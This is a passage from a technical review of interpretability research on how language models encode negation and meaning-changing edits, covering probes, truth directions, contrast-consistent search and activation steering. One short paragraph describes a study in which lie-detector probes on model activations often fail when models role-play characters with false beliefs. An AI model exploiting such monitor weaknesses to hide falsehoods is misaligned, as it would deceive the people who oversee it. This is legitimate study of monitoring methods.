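For the second check, the researchers estimated a label subspace, removed it from every difference and measured selectivity again. The label subspace accounted for 87.8% of the variance in the differences and overlapped strongly with the operation subspaces. Removing it raised the average selectivity from 1.185 to 2.841. They conclude that the differences still contain structure specific to the operations after the label is removed.

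The conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the increase means less than it seems to. As an invented example, suppose an operation's own differences have a projection energy of 118.5 on its subspace and the other operations' differences have 100, a ratio of 1.185. If a shared component contributes 90 to both, removing it leaves 28.5 and 10, and the ratio rises to 2.85 even though the part specific to the operation has not grown. In the real data, about an eighth of the variance remained after the removal. The removed part may also have contained more than the label, because the researchers found the label subspace with singular value decomposition, which picks out the directions of greatest variation whether or not they track the label.

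The other two checks were less informative. The first compared the depths at which classifiers best predicted the label and the operation. In the attention output of Phi-3 Mini, they predicted the label best 97% of the way through the model and the operation best at 39%, but in Gemma 3 4B the two depths were the same. In the second check, steering with one operation's direction disturbed operations with the same label no more than operations with a different label.

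### Edited words, length and choice of sentences

None of these checks tests whether the classifier relied on the edited words or the sentence length. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that confounds may remain after their controls. The more specific objections below are this report's, based on their published tables and examples.

The main control for the six-way accuracy was a set of random subspaces, which a fitted subspace could beat just by capturing the word "not". The comparison also favored the fitted subspaces, because the researchers reported their accuracy at the best layer but averaged the random baseline over all layers.

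If the full dataset resembles the published examples, a classifier could identify the operation in many pairs by detecting "not", "no" and the part of speech of the changed word. Every negation pair adds a negation marker, and the published example of quantification adds the word "no". The examples of antonymy change a verb ("hired" to "fired", "completed" to "abandoned"), while those of abstraction, specification and co-hyponymy change a noun or add to it.

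Splitting the pairs into training and test sets does not prevent this, because the same substituted words can appear in both. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a probe on BERT, an early Google model, to judge whether one word was a more general term for another. The probe scored above 90% when the specific word had appeared in training and only the general one was new, but below 60%, close to guessing, when both words were new.

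In Qwen2.5 3B, the MLP output gave its best accuracy, 95.9%, at layer 1, the second of 36 layers. By that point, only two layers of attention could have carried information about the edit to the last token, where the researchers took their measurements. A word's identity is one of the simplest things to carry. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover each input token from the activation at its own position, and found this easiest in the earliest layers. This evidence is indirect, since the last token of the prompt is not the edited word. Still, we would expect such high accuracy at layer 1 if the classifier relied on words.

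Sentence length is another cue. Negation and abstraction lengthen the median hypothesis by two tokens, quantification lengthens it by one, and the other three operations leave it unchanged. Extra tokens also shift the position of every later token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) avoids negation pairs partly because this shift makes it harder for subtraction to cancel what the two sentences share, and instead uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet".

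Even the unedited sentences differ between operations, because Claude generated each operation's pairs separately, with their own premises. The original hypotheses have 4 to 6 tokens for antonymy but 4 to 12 for co-hyponymy, and the median premise has 8 tokens for specification and 12 for quantification. If the effect of an edit on the activations depends on the surrounding sentence, a classifier could use these differences to tell the operations apart without recognising the edit. Applying all six edits to every premise, as in the example about engineers, would remove this cue.

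A simple way to test for word effects is to run the same classification on the words alone. He, Chen and colleagues (2024) included this baseline in *Decoding Probing*, an early study that combined minimal pairs with probes at every layer. They used BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". For each set, they trained one classifier to recognise the grammatical sentences from GPT-2 XL's activations and another to do so from averages of GloVe word vectors, which contain no information about word order or context.

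The word-only classifier scored above 0.9 out of 1 on 26 of the 67 sets, and did particularly well on sentences about quantifiers. He and colleagues excluded those 26 sets before drawing conclusions about GPT-2 XL. On the remaining 41, the model needed about 14 of its 48 layers to approach its best score on purely syntactic contrasts, and about 20 on contrasts that also involve meaning. Aljaafari and colleagues report no comparable baseline, so we can't tell how much of their 95% a word-only classifier would match.

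More recent work suggests that a classifier could often tell the two sides of a contrast apart from vocabulary alone. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examines 1,036 contrasts between opposite concepts, using stories matched on premise, characters and genre. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases separated the two sides with a median score of 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With shuffled labels, it scored between 0.48 and 0.50. Stories leave far more room for different wording than one-word edits do, but the result shows that matching texts on premise, characters and genre can still leave differences in vocabulary.

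Researchers can largely rule out such explanations if they plan for them. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, computed the mean difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. They first subtracted the average activation for each token, so that the token's identity could not produce the result. In a pair such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", their probes detected no signal just before the critical word and a clear one from that word on. Probes trained on one kind of error detected another kind in many cases, and more often in larger models.

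They also retrained the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had relied on probability, their performance should have dropped sharply, but no model's average drop exceeded 3.2 percentage points.

### The same edit in different sentences

Averaging differences makes sense only if an edit has a similar effect in different sentences. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, using 104 models and 150,000 minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Russian. Each pair contrasts a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, so the study concerns grammar more than changes of meaning. The researchers computed an activation difference for every pair near the end of the sentence, at five layers per model, then measured the cosine similarity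 between the differences.

Zhou and colleagues initially assumed that subtraction cancels everything a pair has in common, including topic and meaning. The results only partly support this. When two English sentences were closer in meaning, the activation differences of their pairs tended to be somewhat more alike. The correlation was weak, but there should be none if subtraction removed the content completely. They conclude that the effect of an edit depends to some extent on its context.

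There were many exceptions in both directions. One pair changes "Stephanie imagined that Omar respected her" to "respected herself", and another changes "Beth thinks that Ronald hates her" to "hates herself". The sentences have little meaning in common (a similarity below 0.3), but the differences had a cosine above 0.6. This could reflect a shared grammatical effect, but it could equally come from the words, since both edits replace "her" with "herself".

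Differences were much more alike within a narrow grammatical phenomenon than between phenomena. When the researchers grouped phenomena into broader categories, this gap roughly halved at each step. One would expect this pattern if the models represent specific constructions rather than broad types of rule. Shared words could also explain it, if pairs within a narrow category tend to involve the same words.

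Comparing languages removes most of the shared vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine between English and Chinese differences for the same type of phenomenon was only 0.049 for agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to, 0.018 for polarity items (words such as "ever" that need a negative context) and 0.014 for questions and similar constructions that displace part of a sentence. For each English type, the matching Chinese type had the highest average, although the margin for polarity items was 0.00003. Some mismatched types were more alike than matching ones. For example, Chinese displacement constructions were more similar to English pronoun agreement (0.027) than to English displacement constructions (0.014). Such low similarity could mean that the differences mainly reflect words, or that the model represents each language's grammar separately.

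The models' similarity rankings overlapped moderately. For a given English pair, two models shared on average 47% of the pairs they ranked in the most similar 1%. The figure was 41% for Chinese and 14% for Russian, and the researchers attribute the variation to how much of each language was in the models' training data.

Context dependence is a particular problem for the six-operation study because it used different sentences for different operations. Its classifier may have learned, in part, the difference between editing the kind of sentence Claude wrote for antonymy and editing the kind it wrote for co-hyponymy.

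### Reading the difference as words

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) applies the logit lens to an activation difference instead of to a single activation, which is a more direct way to see what the difference contains. This gives a list of tokens that the edit makes more likely and a list of those it makes less likely.

One example compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the ordinary logit lens gives similar, uninformative words for both prompts, such as "not" and "more". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels what they share. From layer 8 on, the "hot dog" side of the difference gives words such as "fried", "crispy" and "delicious", and the "cold dog" side later gives "grooming" and "Paw". The difference at the last token therefore contains more than the identity of the edited word,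 since "hot" alone would not suggest "crispy".

Even this one-word edit changes several things at once. Tuomi built separate directions for whether something is edible, whether it is a pet and how hot it is, and found that the difference had a substantial component along each. He then moved the activation for "cold dog" towards "hot dog" at layer 20, along these directions separately and in combination, and measured how far the prediction shifted from animal words to food words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift was 0.03 for the edible direction alone, 0.01 for the pet direction alone and 0.98 for the two together. Moving along the temperature direction had no effect, alone or in combination, even though a probe could have read the temperature from the difference.

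Tuomi also shows that an irrelevant edit can easily obscure a relevant one. In one test, one prompt describes reading a novel, the other describes watching a lecture, and both end in "dull". The difference at the last token decodes to words such as "literary" and "readers" on one side and "seminar" and "students" on the other. When one prompt ends in "boring" instead, the difference at layer 1 becomes up to ten times as large, and most of the top tokens are word endings such as "ers" and "ly". The contrast between novel and lecture becomes readable again only in the last few layers. It is therefore better to measure at a token that is the same in both prompts. Aljaafari and colleagues do this by editing only the hypothesis and measuring at the end of the prompt.

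The method can miss information that is present. In Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the difference at the word "dog" produced no food words near the top of the list. Tuomi then trained a probe to distinguish food nouns such as "steak" and "burger" from animal nouns such as "poodle" and "kitten". Applied to the word "dog", the probe classified "hot dog" as food and "cold dog" as an animal with near certainty in all three models. This is a stronger decoding result than most, because the probe was not trained on these phrases and was applied to the same word in both.

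The particular tokens should not be given much weight. Tuomi read four other contrasts in five versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. The top ten tokens from two versions overlapped by only 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in every version, each difference favoured words for the intended concept over words for its opposite. The examples are also selective, because Tuomi chose them from several hundred readings and judged by eye whether a list of tokens made sense.

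Tuomi did not study negation, which would be difficult for the method because "not" usually adds a token and may not favour any particular words.

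## Evidence from transfer: do truth directions survive negation?

The classifiers in the decoding studies may have learned only to recognise "not". Transfer tests remove this shortcut. Researchers train a probe to separate true from false statements using only affirmative sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", then test it on "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Australia". Every test sentence contains "not", so detecting the word can't separate the true statements from the false ones.

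A probe that has found a direction for truth should score "Paris is not in Australia" higher than "Paris is not in France". A probe that has only learned which places belong together should do the opposite, because "not" doesn't change which places a sentence mentions. A probe that relies on some unrelated feature of the training sentences should do no better than chance.

Most of these studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, which it can only do if the activations separate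 the two groups well.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses consistency under negation as part of its search for a truth direction and needs no labels. It turns each question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". Only one can be right, so their probabilities of being true should sum to one. Later researchers also used a statement and its negation as the two texts.

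The probe converts an activation $x$ into a probability $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$, where $\theta$ is the direction, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \left[1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time.

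| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the CCS direction means "true". A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would also get a perfect loss, because it would give 1 to one text and 0 to the other in every pair. CCS therefore subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts. Laurito and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge either.

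CCS has also been less reliable than probes trained with labels. In one comparison on unseen topics, CCS averaged 82.3% accuracy, while logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, averaged 94.5%.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler made that comparison in *Truth is Universal* (2024) to explain an earlier failure. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a small neural network to recognise true statements from a model's activations, using only affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negated sentences and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the training sentences. Marks and Tegmark then found that probes trained on both kinds of sentence transferred to new topics. It remained unclear whether models have one truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements.

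Bürger and colleagues describe the activation of a statement with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$, the polarity, be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and points the opposite way for negated ones.

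| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is $+1$ whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". So in these examples $t_P$ tracks whether the sentence names a correct pairing, and only $t_G$ accounts for the negation.

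The formula also predicts when transfer will fail. Affirmative statements separate along $t_G + t_P$, so a probe trained on them will find roughly that direction. True and false negated statements lie along $t_G - t_P$ instead. Their score on the probe, measured from their own average, is

$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

The probe works on negations if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, performs at chance if they are equally long, and reverses its labels if $t_P$ is longer. Noise also affects real probes, which may weight the two directions differently.

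The same formula gives the activation difference for a minimal pair. Inserting "not" flips both $\tau$ and $p$, so $\tau p$ stays the same and $t_P$ cancels:

$$\Delta = (\mu_{\text{neg}} - \mu_{\text{aff}}) - 2\tau\, t_G.$$

The first part is the same for every pair on a topic and could reflect the word "not" or a general negation direction. The second part reflects the change in truth value, so it points one way if the original statement was true and the other way if it was false. In a dataset with equal numbers of true and false originals, the second part cancels out of the mean difference and remains only in the centred subspace. If all the originals are true, it becomes part of the mean, much as the change of label can in Aljaafari and colleagues' pairs.

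A truth direction that also classifies negated statements correctly is therefore evidence that the model has computed the result of applying "not", but it does not show that the model represents negation as a separate operation.

To test their account, Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics, including city locations, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, and made negated versions by inserting "not". They recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, learned both directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction classified affirmative statements well, but its accuracy on negated ones was almost 0%, as the formula predicts.

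In this test they first subtracted the average of each test set, separately for affirmative and negated sentences, which supplied the midpoint between true and false. Their full classifier, which combined the general direction with an estimate of polarity, did not use this step. It reached 93.9% on unseen topics, about the same as ordinary logistic regression. On sentences joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from its training data, it did better than logistic regression (75.1% against 70.2%). They found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B.

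Two of their other results limit the account. True and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated along the general direction but not along the polarity-sensitive one, even though they are affirmative. This may be because $t_P$ reflects learned associations between names, which two arbitrary numbers lack. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction learned from affirmative and negated statements no longer transferred. The model apparently also has features that track truth within a single topic.

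### Model, probe or layer?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute failed transfer mostly to a weakness in the language model, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, in eight versions of Llama. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. It succeeded on four topics in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. From the chat version of Llama 2 13B upward, the choice of probe made little difference.

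They also checked that the truth direction came from the trained model and not from the probes themselves. When they replaced the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones, the probes' scores on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

The evidence that better models represent truth more consistently is weaker than it appears from the counts, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also tested only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread.

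How well a truth probe transfers to negated statements depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, using affirmative statements about cities. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes from layer 4 onward were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. The probes from the middle layers transferred well.

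The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of the two directions explained:

| Layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Polarity-sensitive direction | General truth direction | Expected transfer to negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | near chance |
| 16 | declining | larger of the two | successful |

The last column comes from the formula above, with explained variation as a rough measure of squared length. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. This may also explain the mixed results for Llama 3.1 8B in the previous study, which also used layer 12. If the two directions are about equally strong there, small differences between topics could move the AUROC above or below 0.5. A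 weaker model might also apply negation at a later layer, or not at all, and testing a single layer can't distinguish these possibilities.

Sentence polarity alone can't explain the reversal, although Poulis and colleagues attribute it to early probes capturing polarity. A probe that only detected negation would give all the negated statements similar scores, for an AUROC of about 0.5. A probe with an AUROC close to 0 must detect whether the city and country match while ignoring the effect of "not". Most likely, the activation at the full stop first reflects whether they match, and "not" changes the represented truth value only after about layer 10. The model could still have combined "not" with other words in earlier layers, at positions that the researchers did not probe.

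If other models apply negation at a similar depth, information that a sentence contains a negation may be available well before the model applies it. Aljaafari and colleagues could identify the operation almost perfectly at layer 7 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. At a similar depth in Llama 3.1 8B, the truth probes still gave reversed answers on negated statements.

Even in later layers, a truth direction that works on negated statements can fail on other inputs. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. Its AUROC on lists of five cities was 0.57, while a probe trained on those lists reached 0.82, so the activations for the longer lists contained truth information that the first probe missed. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the learned directions, which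 became nearly perpendicular to the originals for simple factual statements. Adding only the question kept the directions close to the originals.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that when a probe fails to transfer, a general truth direction may still exist that the probe did not find. They add that successful transfer does not rule out further directions specific to one domain.

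Probes can also fail when models role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the comparison was between correct and incorrect answers given under the same persona. The paper recommends training probes on data in which truth is not correlated with other properties. For negation, this means including true and false statements in both affirmative and negated form.

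### Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) used CCS to test whether 16 models treat opposite statements consistently. Each statement expresses either a harmful belief, often a stereotype, or a safe alternative. In some pairs, one sentence negates the other with "not". In others, the two sentences are worded differently, as in "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead".

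The researchers added "Yes" and "No" to each sentence, which gives four probabilities per pair. Write $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the safe sentence with "Yes" and "No", and $\bar{x}^+$ and $\bar{x}^-$ for the harmful one. The first metric, the Contradiction Index, is high when the probe accepts both sentences or rejects both:

$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-).$$

The second, Polar Consistency, measures whether accepting one sentence goes with rejecting the other. It combines two gaps, $d_1 = p(x^+) - p(\bar{x}^-)$ and $d_2 = p(x^-) - p(\bar{x}^+)$:

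$$PC = s \cdot \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2}{2}.$$

Here $s$ is $+1$ if the probe prefers the same sentence under "Yes" and "No", and $-1$ if its preference changes. Despite the name, values near zero are best.

Suppose the probe assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.92 after the safe sentence and 0.14 after the harmful one, with the rest going to "No". CI is then 0.198 and PC is 0.004. If the probabilities of "Yes" are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the probe accepts both sentences, and CI rises to 0.766 and PC to 0.533. A probe that always answers 0.5 gets a perfect PC of 0 but a CI of 0.5, so a study needs both metrics.

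As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt", which removes the negation but keeps the extra word ("are not inferior" becomes "are ttt inferior"). In the larger models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the average PC was worse by 0.274 and the average CI by 0.322 with "ttt" than with "not". Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed these averages by only 0.030 and 0.073. They conclude that the metrics reflect meaningful polarity, not surface patterns.

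The control rules out an effect of merely adding a word, but "ttt" differs from "not" in form as well as meaning. A probe that detected whether "Yes" followed a sentence containing "not" could score well on both metrics without using either sentence's meaning, and its cue would disappear when "ttt" replaced "not". The accuracy threshold provides some protection against this. In the negation dataset, 52.8% of harmful statements and 47.5% of safe ones contain "not", so the word alone would separate them with only about 53% accuracy. The analysis included only layers with at least 62.5% accuracy, which is still a low threshold. About half the layers in the larger models exceeded it, compared with 19% in the smaller ones.

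The study also concerns harmful and safe beliefs, which are not the same as false and true ones. CCS uses no labels to specify which distinction to find, so its direction could partly reflect social approval.

### From a premise to a hypothesis

NLI involves two sentences, and context can change truth directions considerably. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and became more alike in the middle layers.

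Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether a hypothesis's position along a truth direction responds correctly to its premise. They used science facts and descriptions of pictures. They negated a sentence by stating that it was "incorrect" instead of inserting "not". This avoids a problem with ordinary negation, since "four children are not playing" still suggests that there are four children.

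The table shows the average probability that a logistic regression probe gave to hypotheses in Llama 2 7B, at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The researchers trained the probe on hypotheses without premises.

| Hypothesis | No premise | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, entailed by the premise | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Science, contradicted by the premise | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
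| Pictures, entailed by the premise | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Pictures, contradicted by the premise | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Affirming the premise moved the hypothesis in the right direction in every row, but denying it moved the hypothesis the same way. For the picture descriptions, denial had the larger effect. The probe's direction responded to the content of the premise without properly accounting for the denial, much as the early-layer probes were insensitive to "not". Schouten and colleagues note that a model could reasonably rely on its own judgement of a premise, regardless of whether the text affirms or denies it. That might explain the results for science facts, but the model could not check descriptions of pictures it had never seen.

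Irrelevant premises also affected the probes. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated or scrambled sentence often shifted the probability about as much as a relevant one. Training with affirmed premises cut this to roughly half. The researchers conclude that the probes do not justify attributing beliefs to these models.

They then tested whether the truth direction plays a causal role. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they took premises described as correct and moved the activations at the word "correct" and the following full stop towards "false". They did not intervene on the hypothesis, and measured its position along the same direction. Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, by at most about ten percentage points.

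The opposite movements are the most informative part of this result because they show that the effect depended on how the two sentences were related. A change that simply spread from the premise to everything after it would have moved both kinds of hypothesis towards "false". The result therefore supports the researchers' conclusion that truth directions mediate inference from context. Directions from logistic regression had a smaller effect than those from two other methods, even though logistic regression gave the most accurate probes for the same dataset in Llama 2 7B. The experiment measured a probe's output for the hypothesis, so it does not show whether the intervention would also change the model's answer.

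## Evidence from steering: adding the difference back into the model

A probe can find a truth direction that handles negation correctly even if that direction doesn't affect the model's answer. Steering tests whether a direction does affect the answer. If a direction encodes the effect of inserting "not", adding it to the activations while the model reads a sentence without "not" should make the model respond as if the word were there.

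### The forward and inverse tests

Aljaafari and colleagues steer at one layer at a time, replacing the residual stream $h^{(l)}(x)$ with

$$h^{(l)}(x) + \alpha\, v_o^{(l)}.$$

Here $v_o^{(l)}$ is a direction of length one for operation $o$, and the strength $\alpha$ sets how much of it is added. The forward test adds the direction to an unedited input, such as one with the hypothesis "The company hired new engineers", and measures how often the model switches from "entailment" to the label that the edit would have produced. The inverse test subtracts the direction from an edited input ("The company did not hire new engineers") and measures how often the model returns to "entailment". The *flip rate* is the share of examples that change to the intended label.

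A high flip rate can occur even when the added direction doesn't represent negation. A researcher could push any input towards "contradiction" by adding the direction that separates the two labels' scores, without using any examples of negation. A large push can also disrupt the model's processing so badly that it defaults to one label.

Random directions of equal length control for that kind of disruption. They are much less useful for detecting a label direction, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction and will rarely push towards a label. Detecting a label direction requires other controls, such as applying one operation's direction to another operation's examples.

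### Six operations in natural language inference

Aljaafari and colleagues compared the mean-difference direction for each operation with an SVD direction, the main axis of the operation's differences. The main text describes computing this axis without centring the differences, but the appendix describes centring them first. With centring, the axis can be perpendicular to the mean difference, so there is no particular reason to expect that adding it will add the operation. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.459 for quantification to 0.810 for specification, which is compatible with either description. SVD also leaves the sign of a direction open, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it, although the sign determines which way steering pushes the activations.

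"Detecting Semantic Operations in Language Model Activations with Contrastive Probing" tested steering strengths of 5, 10 and 20 at every layer. Steering changed the predictions of three models but never flipped a label in Gemma 3 4B. The table shows the highest flip rates for the other three, in percent, first for the mean-difference direction and then for the SVD direction.

| Operation | Phi-3 Mini, forward | Qwen2.5 3B, forward | Qwen3 1.7B, forward | Phi-3 Mini, inverse | Qwen2.5 3B, inverse | Qwen3 1.7B, inverse |
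|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 96 / 56 | 6 / 0 | 56 / 6 | 28 / 0 | 98 / 100 | 30 / 62 |
| Antonymy | 78 / 74 | 100 / 0 | 20 / 6 | 50 / 10 | 92 / 2 | 48 / 80 |
| Quantification | 26 / 30 | 22 / 68 | 42 / 12 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 28 / 100 |
| Abstraction | 58 / 14 | 20 / 10 | 6 / 2 | 100 / 50 | 92 / 100 | 22 / 76 |
| Specification | 46 / 8 | 96 / 96 | 4 / 6 | 84 / 74 | 68 / 44 | 64 / 66 |
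| Co-hyponymy | 16 / 12 | 98 / 100 | 14 / 14 | 100 / 100 | 54 / 44 | 50 / 60 |

In Phi-3 Mini, adding the mean difference for negation made the model answer "contradiction" for 96% of the unedited hypotheses, compared with 56% for the SVD direction. However, the mean difference did not consistently outperform the SVD direction. Its average advantage over the three models and both tests was 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.157$).

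Adding an operation and removing it gave very different results. In Phi-3 Mini, adding negation worked far more often than subtracting it (96% against 28%), while in Qwen2.5 3B, subtracting it worked far more often (98% against 6%). In Qwen3 1.7B, the mean difference was usually the better direction for adding an operation, but the SVD direction was better for removing all six. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that the best directions for inducing an operation differ from the best ones for removing it.

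The asymmetry could also come from the labels. The forward test needs a switch away from "entailment" and the inverse test needs a switch towards it, so a model that drifts towards one label when disturbed would do well on one test and badly on the other. The researchers ran random directions of matching length, but their table of per-operation rates doesn't list the random rates. It also reports only the best of 84 to 108 combinations of layer and strength, depending on the model, so a fair random baseline would have to be the best of the same number of attempts.

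Co-hyponymy in Qwen2.5 3B gives a more specific reason for caution. At every reported depth, the mean-difference and SVD directions for this operation were nearly perpendicular, yet steering with them flipped 98% and 100% of the examples to "neutral", respectively. They can't both be the single direction for replacing engineers with designers. The model may have more than one way to reach the same answer, or steering at this strength may produce "neutral" in many directions.

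The results for antonymy and negation in Qwen2.5 3B are harder to explain by labels alone. Both operations turn an entailment into a contradiction, but adding the mean difference worked for 100% of the antonymy examples and only 6% of the negation examples. A shared "contradiction" direction should have worked about equally well for both, unless the antonymy examples were easier to flip, which is possible because each operation has its own premises and hypotheses.

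When the researchers reduced the strength to 0.5, 1 or 2, the effects were much smaller. This may be evidence against the directions, depending on how large the differences naturally are in each model, which matters a good deal for Gemma.

### Interference between operations

To test whether a direction is specific to its operation, Aljaafari and colleagues took the SVD direction for one operation and added it, at strength 20, to examples of another. They subtracted the flip rate for random directions and averaged the difference over all layers and all four models. In the main text, the flip rate includes flips to the target label, but in one part of the appendix it includes flips to a different label, so it is unclear which the numbers measure.

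The largest value was 0.112, for the specification direction on antonymy examples. The next largest were specification on quantification (0.095), co-hyponymy on antonymy (0.083), quantification on abstraction (0.081) and specification on abstraction (0.076). Every other pair scored 0.07 or less. Four of the five highest-scoring pairs combine an operation that produces "neutral" with one that produces "contradiction", so a shared label doesn't explain their scores.

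Interference looks rare partly because the average includes Gemma, which hardly responded to any direction, and layers where steering may have had little effect in the other models too. In Qwen2.5 3B, 20 of the 30 pairs scored above 0.07, compared with 12 in Phi-3 Mini and 6 in Qwen3 1.7B.

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that an operation's selectivity does not predict how independent its direction is. Specification had moderate selectivity (1.21) but interfered most with other operations. Abstraction had the highest selectivity (2.13) and interfered much less (0.028 on average). Negation had weak selectivity (1.03) but interfered least (0.018).

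However, negation's low interference score is weak evidence that it is independent of the other operations. Its SVD direction flipped none of the negation examples in Qwen2.5 3B and only 6% in Qwen3 1.7B, and a direction that has little effect on its own operation is unlikely to affect the others. Dividing each interference score by the direction's effect on its own examples would give a fairer comparison.

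### Adding and removing negation in translation

Nguyen and colleagues used translation, which removes much of the ambiguity about labels because the model has to produce a whole sentence. A push towards "contradiction" would not help a model turn "We will finish the chapter tonight" into a Vietnamese sentence saying that the speakers will not finish it.

The researchers tested six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each source language, they computed the mean difference in activations at the verb between 150 negated sentences and their affirmative counterparts. To add a negation, they multiplied this difference by 2, 4 or 6 and added it to the activations of every token in the source sentence, at a single layer. To remove a negation, they subtracted it. They did not modify the activations of the instruction or the generated translation.

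A flip counted only if the output had the intended polarity, was in the requested language, contained no degenerate repetition, and otherwise preserved the content. Content was checked against the model's own unsteered translation of the opposite sentence. The test excluded sentences whose polarity the model got wrong without steering. Human judges agreed with this automatic scoring on 96.5% of 800 outputs from Gemma 3 4B and found only one false success.

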